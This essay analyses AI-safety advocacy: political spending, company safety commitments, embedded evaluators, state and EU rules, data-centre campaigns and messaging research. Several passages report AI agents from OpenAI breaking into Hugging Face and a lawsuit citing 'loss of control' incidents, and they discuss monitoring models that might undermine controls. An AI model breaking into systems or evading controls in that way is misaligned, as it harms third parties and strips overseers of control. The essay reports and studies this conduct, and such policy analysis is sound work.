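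Television advertising does seem to move some votes. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that it matters more in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. None of these studies tested AI super PACs, but they suggest that Leading the Future was right to spend mainly on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group thought primary spending did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. A small effect could have decided a primary as close as Bores's.

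Money seemed to matter little in a few 2026 races. According to The Connector's *The Democrats Who Weren’t Supposed to Win*, Lakesha Womack won a House seat in North Carolina after spending $55,000 by mid-October, compared with the Republican incumbent's nearly $2 million. The article covers surprising winners, so it leaves out the many poorly funded candidates who lost.

### Did the advertisements mention AI?

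Many of the advertisements were not explicitly about AI. The first one that Leading the Future's Republican arm ran for Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, promised only "promoting American technology investment", Gold reported. Wieder's *'I got crushed'* describes an advertisement that praised the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies. Another simply quoted Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported. Leading the Future attacked Bores partly for having worked at Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, although one of Palantir's founders had donated to Leading the Future.

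Advertising on issues other than AI is sensible if the aim is to win a seat, since voters may care more about drug prices. But a group that wins with an advertisement about drug prices can't claim that voters endorsed its AI policy. Some advertisements did discuss AI. One from Alliance for a Better Future in Kansas promoted AI and warned against left-wing plans to regulate it, and the candidate it supported lost.

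Local votes on data centres are better evidence of what voters wanted, because voters were deciding directly on AI infrastructure. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. But these votes are weak evidence that voters worry about extinction, since people may oppose a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills.

### Can a group win by frightening other lawmakers?

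Leading the Future may have cared less about one Manhattan seat than about deterring other legislators. Transformer compares the attack on Bores with the cryptocurrency industry's campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. The industry spent more than $40 million against Brown, and his defeat was a warning to other politicians not to oppose it. On this view, $8 million would be well spent if it stopped a dozen legislators from sponsoring AI bills, even if Bores would have lost anyway.

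Some evidence suggests that the warning didn't work well. Lasher also called for AI safeguards and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI company. NDTV Profit reported that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. The group also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Brown returned to the Senate in November despite the $64 million spent in Ohio, and White argues that lawmakers now have less reason to fear the cryptocurrency industry.

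These examples don't settle the question, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing legislators who plan to run for higher office, and so have reason to fear a super PAC, with those who are retiring. Suppose the share sponsoring an AI safety bill was 20 per cent in both groups before the Bores primary. A year later it is 12 per cent among the ambitious legislators and 18 per cent among the retiring ones. The estimated effect of the threat would be:

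(12 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −6 percentage points

Subtracting the change among retiring legislators would remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a shortage of time in the session. It would not remove the effect of public anger about AI, which pushes ambitious legislators towards regulation more than retiring ones and could hide a real deterrent effect. A survey would avoid this problem if researchers reminded a random half of the legislators about the money spent against Bores, then asked all of them whether they would sponsor a bill. However, some legislators might say yes anonymously but be unwilling to sponsor the bill publicly.

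Access to the winners is another possible benefit. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which studies money in politics, told Scripps News that the spending would "pay off once the new Congress takes office". Votes in 2027 and 2028 will provide some evidence, but groups choose candidates who already agree with them. Evaluators would therefore have to compare the winners with similar members whom no AI group supported, using what both had said about AI before the spending.

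Leading the Future also needs fewer votes in Congress than Public First does. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill. To pass a bill, Public First must help assemble a majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate, and then get the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

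## Does a clear win reduce the risk?

Suppose Public First gets its majority, and the president signs a law requiring every frontier developer to have a safety plan. The campaign would have won by any reasonable victory condition, but nobody would know yet whether AI had become less dangerous, because a company can write a safety plan without changing how it trains or releases its models.

Evaluators can sometimes find out within a day whether a target did what a campaign demanded, but it is much harder to find out whether this made a catastrophe less likely. They can only trace the steps by which the target's action is supposed to prevent harm and look for any that could fail.

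### Four ways a win can come to nothing

Weak wording lets a target keep its promise without doing what the campaigners wanted. For example, a ban on training runs above a certain size achieves little if a developer can split one run into two. Ruthenis thought that lobbying that ended in such loopholes would also use up political capital that advocates might need later.

Poor enforcement means nobody checks whether the target has complied, or breaking the rule costs less than following it. For example, Ruthenis feared that a company could obey the law by setting up a safety committee that defers to management. A campaign can reduce this danger by demanding rules on who appoints the committee's members, who pays them and whether they can publish their objections.

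Substitution happens when the work moves to another company or place. When Google left Project Maven, other contractors took over the work. If the replacement is less careful than the original target, a win can even increase the risk.

Reversal is the simplest of the four. Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons after less than seven years. A promise about AI safety may matter only once, when a dangerous model is ready and keeping the promise is most expensive. A company could therefore keep its promise for years and still abandon it before it did any good.

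These losses multiply. As an invented example, suppose a rule would reduce some risk by 10 per cent if it worked perfectly. Its wording covers 60 per cent of the dangerous activity, companies obey it 70 per cent of the time, 20 per cent of the work it stops moves elsewhere, and it stays in force for half of the period that matters:

10% × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 1.7%

Together these figures remove five sixths of the benefit, although none looks disastrous alone. The real factors also affect one another. For example, stricter enforcement gives companies more reason to move the work or to lobby for repeal.

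### Goodhart's law

Campaigners can make these problems worse by choosing a demand mainly because it is easy to measure. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it.

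Suppose an advocacy group notices that the developers with the longest safety reports have the fewest dangerous incidents. Careful developers run more tests, so they have more to write about. The group demands that every report be at least 100 pages long, and it wins. A careless developer can now fill the pages with background material and large charts without running any extra tests. Length was a fair sign of care when developers gained nothing from it, but readers can no longer use it to judge care now that every report is long.

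The group would do better to demand the tests themselves, and to have an outsider choose some of them after the developer has finished the model. The developer would then find it hard to prepare for the tests without also becoming more careful.

### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them the next year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and assessed the companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, agreed 76 per cent of the time, and settled their disagreements with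 their co-authors.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit 17.)

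The average of 53 per cent may understate how well companies kept their promises, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence for just one of the eight commitments, and they may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. But some scores are too high. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because several make neither and passed automatically.

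The scores also don't show how much the White House commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the commitments' vague wording and the lack of a system for monitoring companies.

The commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit look stricter. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below them, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But each company could choose its own thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed, and eight had not published the safety framework they had promised.

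The non-profit SaferAI has made the most detailed assessment of the other twelve. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. A framework that combined the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54.

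These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so that result may need to be treated with caution. Still, some gaps are serious. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow the whole industry to become less careful together.

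Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promised and gave OpenAI 33 per cent. Wang and colleagues, who looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises, gave it 83 per cent. The scales aren't comparable, but a company can easily do well at keeping vague promises and still have an inadequate safety policy.

A campaign that counts publication of a document as success can win even when the document has lost most of its value, as happened with xAI's framework. The company's draft named specific levels of ability that would count as dangerous. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its test results. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's levels on tests of hacking ability. In August xAI published the final framework, as The Midas Project and others had pressed it to do, but without those levels.

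### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. According to the text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its safeguards. Many people in AI safety supported such policies as a way to buy time. In the plan described in *Have we already lost?* (2026), companies would promise to stop once the danger became clear, and could keep working until then.

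The pledge had a target, an act and a trigger, so it seems to meet most of the criteria for a measurable demand. In practice, the trigger was hard to recognise. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

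Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. It gave three reasons: competition, the lack of effective regulation, and the concern that some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide. For the third, it cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy. Outsiders can at least notice an open reversal more easily than a quiet change in definitions.

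Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. *Have we already lost?* now takes the view that voluntary commitments by single companies are unlikely to hold, though its author helped write the blog post that set out the idea of such policies. That may be too pessimistic about small commitments. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against biological misuse in May 2025 to comply with its policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. But Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the levels at which a pause would have been most likely, so we don't know whether it would have paused.

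In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders can easily check whether a report has appeared, but will find it harder to judge goals such as starting "moonshot" research on security. The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of the reports, which is more outside scrutiny than a pause that never happened would have provided. The rules also change more often than before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions between April and July, as many as there were versions before 2026. The list doesn't show how much each revision changed.

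### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The demand is plausibly connected to the danger. Outside testers have usually seen a model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model may do damage inside the company long before then, and that the risk depends heavily on how well the company monitors it. The behaviour behind that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, arose much too early in development for tests of the finished model to catch it.

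Neither chief executive had defined "employee-like" precisely, which left room for argument. Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a joint business group. Several evaluators had published a letter arguing against such ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its findings. METR is a non-profit with a long record of testing models, so this arrangement is much closer to what the pledge suggested.

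OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests of alignment. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

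Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She thinks that only two of the four organisations may talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Ordinary employees don't work under these conditions. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

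The rules on publication are more mixed. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also has the right to describe the limits on its work, including any refusal by OpenAI to confirm a statement, which lets outsiders judge how far to trust the findings.

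Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. On the published terms, he is right. Staff may also be reluctant to help. Two of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

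Even full access would give evaluators only information. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warns that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development. A better test than the number of evaluators would be whether a company ever delays a release or retrains a model because of an evaluator's findings. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, its work will last until about March 2027, so it's too early to apply that test.

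### The White House accord

On 29 September, between those pledges and the first agreements, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page agreement with four layers of control:

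- Each company monitors what its models can do, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the controls.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

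Outsiders can check whether each company has named an evaluator and a board committee, but not easily whether the internal team has real power or whether the committee does more than approve what it receives. The accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could hire evaluators to do entirely different things and both claim to comply. The White House made a similar mistake in 2023, when it asked for vague promises and arranged no monitoring.

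The accord may even have made the September pledges easier to weaken. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it said they supported its commitments under the accord, which includes independent assessment but not employee-level access. Mowshowitz noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Campaigners should therefore keep citing the first promise, with its date and exact words, because a company that has made two promises will prefer to report on the easier one. The signatories did agree that their measures might later become law, and a law would be worth more than the accord.

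### Have the Californian and European rules changed anything?

Mandatory rules should avoid some of these problems. California's disclosure law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and sending its framework to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission could not impose fines under these rules until August 2026, so there has been little time to see their effects.

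They have clearly changed what companies write. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before the Californian law, SB 53, took effect. It says it uses this document to meet the legal requirements, so the law is almost certainly the reason the document exists. But Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's voluntary policy instead, because it was more comprehensive. When Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, two months after publishing the framework, SB 53 didn't prevent this, since it doesn't require developers to have such a pledge.

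There is less evidence that the rules have changed how companies train or release models. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company can reduce its exposure by promising less, so the law could encourage vaguer frameworks, though nobody has shown that it has. xAI dropped the specific thresholds from its final framework in August 2025, before California passed its law but after xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European code.

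The hardest test so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while both sets of rules were in force. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The rules did not prevent these incidents, but the suit shows that a state is willing to act against a frontier developer. The suit is stronger evidence for SB 53 if it relies on duties that the law created than if it relies on older laws that would have applied anyway.

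Researchers could learn more by repeating SaferAI's assessment, since SaferAI plans to keep the same criteria. They could compare the change in scores at companies large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties with the change at smaller ones such as Magic, a start-up that also published a framework. If scores rose only at the large companies, the law would be a likely cause, although the European rules affect some companies of both kinds. Because a better framework is only a promise, researchers would also need to count delayed releases, added safeguards and serious incidents, allowing for the fact that incidents look more common when a law requires companies to report them.

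### Halting data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have some of the clearest results of any campaigns that affect AI. If a council refuses permission or voters reject a project, the developer can't build there. Voters rejected projects in nearly all of the ballot measures that Stan counted in 2026. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, had earlier estimated that this opposition blocked $18 billion of construction and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025.

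These figures measure success for people who don't want a data centre nearby. For AI risk, it matters whether developers end up with less computing power, or get it later. Even the delayed projects in Data Center Watch's estimate may matter little, since a company can use another site while it waits. Many data centres are also unrelated to advanced AI, because they store files or run ordinary websites.

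A project can easily survive a defeat, as one did in Tucson, Arizona. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer kept the site and redesigned the cooling system to use much less water. This was a real gain for residents worried about water, but it did little for anyone who had joined them to slow down AI.

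Work can also move across a border. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity, and resumed in 2022. Over the following years, developers built one of the region's largest clusters next door in the Malaysian state of Johor. Johor had cheaper land and power, so some of the construction would have happened there anyway, but the pause gave companies a strong reason to look outside Singapore.

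Evaluators would need to track what developers build after a campaign blocks a project. Suppose local campaigns block ten projects of 100 megawatts each, and developers build nine of them elsewhere a year late. Counting wins would give a total of 1,000 megawatts stopped, but the lasting reduction would be only 100 megawatts, plus a one-year delay to the other 900. The effect would be even smaller if developers had planned more sites than they could find electricity for, because another site would use the available chips and power.

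Statewide halts would make relocation harder, especially if several neighbouring states acted together, because good sites need a large supply of electricity and a fast connection to the grid. But a company can train a model in one state and sell it in all of them, so a single state that wants the investment can undo much of the effect. Developers might also move to countries where safety regulators have less influence over them. A limit on computing power would be more reliable if it applied to the developer wherever it built.

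The campaigns may help indirectly. Ruthenis suggested that movements hostile to large companies could be useful allies for people worried about AI, and politicians who have seen voters reject so many data centres may become more willing to regulate the industry. But the alliance is fragile because the two groups want different things. A developer can offer residents quieter fans, lower electricity bills or a new school, and if they accept, the opposition ends while the computing power stays the same.

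## How does directness trade off against reliability?

Advocates can try to reduce AI risk by demanding a ban on training more capable models, demanding a law that requires outside audits, or making the public more worried. A ban is the most direct, because there would be no more capable models to control. An audit law works only if auditors find and report the danger and somebody with the power to stop the model acts on the report. Public concern is the least direct, because worried voters have to influence politicians, who then have to pass a law that works.

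The most direct demands usually meet the strongest resistance, because the dangerous activity is also the profitable one. Developers, investors, chip makers and governments that fear a foreign rival would all have reason to oppose a ban. In addition, cheap measures that remove a lot of danger should win support early, so the remaining effective measures will tend to be expensive.

Cheap measures can stall too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, gives the example of checking orders for synthetic DNA to make it harder to build a biological weapon. The checks would cost relatively little and the US government's AI plan mentions them, but they are still not compulsory.

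Voters also prefer the less direct demand. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, who chose mandatory safety standards over a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. When the only alternative was no rules, they chose a temporary ban by 63 per cent to 17. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when pollsters offered standards as an alternative. Many people who support a ban would apparently accept standards instead, so opponents could weaken a ban campaign by offering a compromise.

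But a modest demand can still be rejected. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a common view among advocates that asking for a pause would alienate possible supporters. It then points to California's SB 1047, which was vetoed even though it required fairly little.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Reliability is how likely a campaign is to have its intended effect, rather than no effect or the opposite one. Suppose a funder is considering the campaigns for the ban, the audit law and public concern, and neither law can pass unless somebody campaigns for it. With a campaign, the ban has a 1 per cent chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, say from 30 per cent to 10. The audit law has a 30 per cent chance and would cut the risk by half a point. Work on public concern would raise the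 ban's chance to 1.5 per cent and the audit law's to 36 per cent, but only if the other two campaigns go ahead.

| Campaign | Calculation | Expected cut in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.01 × 20 | 0.20 |
| Audit law | 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Public concern | (0.005 × 20) + (0.06 × 0.5) | 0.13 |

On these figures the ban is the best choice, although it fails 99 times out of 100. The calculation leaves out any harm that a failed campaign does to others. Legislators who have just rejected a ban might see the next AI bill as more of the same. If a failed ban campaign halves the audit law's chance from 30 to 15 per cent, the ban's net value is:

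0.20 − (0.99 × 0.15 × 0.5) ≈ 0.126

The ban now ranks last, but small changes to the guesses would change the order again. Each row in the next table still includes the harm from a failed ban campaign and changes one guess.

| Changed guess | Ban | Audit law | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | **0.15** | 0.13 |
| The ban's chance is 1.2%, not 1% | **0.166** | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| A failed ban campaign cuts the audit law's chance to 25%, not 15% | **0.175** | 0.15 | 0.13 |
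| The audit law cuts risk by 0.2 points, not 0.5 | **0.170** | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Public concern raises the ban's chance to 2%, not 1.5% | 0.126 | 0.15 | **0.23** |

The ban's chance of passing matters most, because each additional tenth of a percentage point reduces risk by about 0.02 points. Nobody can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 1.2 per cent chance for a law that no country has passed. Public concern is worth 0.13 points, but 0.10 of those come from making the ban slightly more likely. Someone who thinks a ban will never pass would value public concern at only 0.03 points.

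How much risk each law would remove is just as uncertain. The CeSIA essay cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who estimated the chance that AI systems take over. He put it at about 45 per cent if the world tries about as hard as it does today, and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement that slows development. He later raised the second figure to about 19 per cent, which reduced the benefit of an agreement from about 38 percentage points to 26.

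A failed campaign could also help the next one, as the defeat of SB 1047 seems to have helped SB 53. If a failed ban campaign raised the audit law's chance of passing from 30 to 36 per cent instead of halving it, the ban would be worth about 0.23 points.

Moderate campaigns can also harm direct ones. Teles and Schmitt warn in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a small reform often convinces politicians they have dealt with a problem, and exhausts the activists who might have pushed for more. Some supporters of an AI moratorium make a similar complaint. They think colleagues who praised companies' voluntary scaling policies, while privately wanting all progress towards AGI to stop, helped Dario Amodei portray a moratorium as extreme. If passing the audit law halved the chance of a ban, the audit campaign's value would fall from 0.15 to 0.12.

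### The case for indirect work

Ruthenis took the term "diffuse factors" from Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 series of posts by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside. The series defines direct impact as impact produced by a simple, short and predictable chain of causes. Direct impact is easy to analyse, but people who look only for short chains miss much of what makes a complicated system safe. For example, children are more likely to survive in richer countries, but nobody can say that a particular child lived because the economy grew.

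Engineers who study accidents in industries such as aviation used to look for a "root cause" that set off a chain of events. Many now ask how pressure to deliver quickly, a small safety budget and managers' attitudes combined to make an accident likely. Hendrycks and Woodside cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who considers an organisation's safety culture the most important thing to fix. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies this way of thinking about accidents to AI research and calls it "simplistic" to require that all work reduce risk directly.

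These examples show that diffuse factors can matter a great deal, but they don't show which ones matter for AI. Researchers know that wealth protects children because they can compare many countries over many years. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that nobody can do this for human extinction, so they recommend factors that have proved useful in other dangerous industries. They also warn that people doing indirect work can lose sight of its purpose, especially when they care less about the original goal.

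Ruthenis thought this kind of work might be the best option with the public. Public concern could help several campaigns at once, including ones nobody has planned yet. The arithmetic above doesn't count those, so it may undervalue public concern.

### What do voters think?

Many people tell pollsters they are worried about AI. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 37 per cent of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race, and 74 per cent that it could concentrate power in technology companies. The AI Policy Institute found concern among 41 per cent of voters under 35 and 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over.

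Opinion of AI also varies between countries. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a survey in which 50 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons thought AI already harmed society, compared with 35 per cent in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than 40 per cent were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. A message that works in the United States may therefore have little effect in Germany.

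Voters' worries about an issue matter less to politicians if voters rarely think about it. Pollsters call the importance that people give to an issue its salience. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw on a June 2025 survey in which about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that organised interests and officials decide policy when salience is low. This would explain how two thirds of voters can support safety standards without getting them. Salience may be rising, since 74 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll expected AI to become a more important political issue.

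### Which messages work?

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The themes included jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

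The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether a message changed their minds or led them to act. A message about jobs could also win support for the wrong policy, such as retraining for office workers. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. Trippenbach and several colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, though the results would be inconvenient for anyone who wants to talk mainly about extinction.

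A longer discussion can change people's views on AI risk, at least briefly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered Kestin's questions and objections. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 gave a higher estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

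People who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates the most, by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits Ruthenis's view that new arguments work better on people who don't know the subject well. But the evidence is weak, because there was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The second survey also came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

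The most detailed recent test came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of the attack, which most participants had not heard about. Participants found catastrophe much more plausible after hearing this script.

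The account of the attack may not fully explain the result. The second script also included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. Even so, the result suggests that campaigners can use a real incident to reach people who distrust company executives.

Participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a way to turn off an AI system in a crisis. If other voters are similar, a campaign for an audit law may not need to frighten anyone first. Fear may matter more for a ban, because people would have to give up much more.

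In an earlier experiment with a similar result, Roniger gave about 1,200 Americans articles on AI risk in different emotional tones. The fearful article raised their sense of danger the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause, but a more hopeful one did more to increase support for regulation in general. A group that measures its success by how worried people are might therefore choose the wrong article for an audit campaign.

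Small studies can make persuasion look easy. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* concludes from a pilot with 100 participants that influencing opinion about AI risk is "highly tractable". Research on other political issues is less encouraging. The CeSIA essay cites experiments in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd.

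### Is political will the bottleneck?

The CeSIA essay argues that policymakers already have enough good ideas for reducing AI risk, but lack the will to use them. By the author's rough estimate, most of the 100 to 1,000 people who most influence policy have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 15 contained the word "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". AI safety organisations in the United States employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher.

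The author declares an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy. The count of submissions may also make the neglect look worse than it is, because a submission can discuss loss of control without using either word. When a reader pointed this out, the author agreed that about 7 per cent of the submissions raised such concerns, though fewer than 1 per cent clearly mentioned extinction or something similar.

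The essay divides political will into four levels. A policymaker first learns that serious people see a large problem, then becomes convinced, then works for safety, and finally champions it even at personal sacrifice. By the author's count, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number had doubled about every five and a half months. Only about three were champions. A campaign that counted speeches would therefore have seen rapid progress even though very few members had become champions.

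One objection is that an accident will eventually persuade everyone, so advocates should wait. The essay argues that an accident can persuade people only if they already know what to look for. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, the author found that some ministers' advisers worried about cyberattacks and others dismissed the news as hype. Few went on to consider loss of control. The Engagious focus groups support the objection more, since an accident convinced participants whom warnings had not. But most participants had not heard about the attack until a researcher described it, so someone still had to explain it to them.

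### Who should be in the coalition?

Even if political will is the bottleneck, advocates disagree about how many causes they should combine to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, favours a broad coalition. It describes a San Francisco protest from the previous month that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In it, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring far more people to a protest than extinction will. Another forum post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, makes the related point that the public has so far not been the side that arrives organised at every stage of lawmaking.

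Anton Leicht, a writer Transformer also interviewed, fears that a movement that tries to address everyone's concerns about AI would drop existential risk, the concern that matters most to its founders. He thinks AI safety's main assets are respected experts and vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

Some evidence already supports Leicht's fear. According to the CeSIA essay, the G7 put child safety first among AI risks at its latest meeting, and its ministers' declaration left out loss of control. The essay also describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed the call for AI red lines. The submission named no specific risk, because the organisations worried that officials might stop reading if it did. CeSIA declined to sign it and sent its own.

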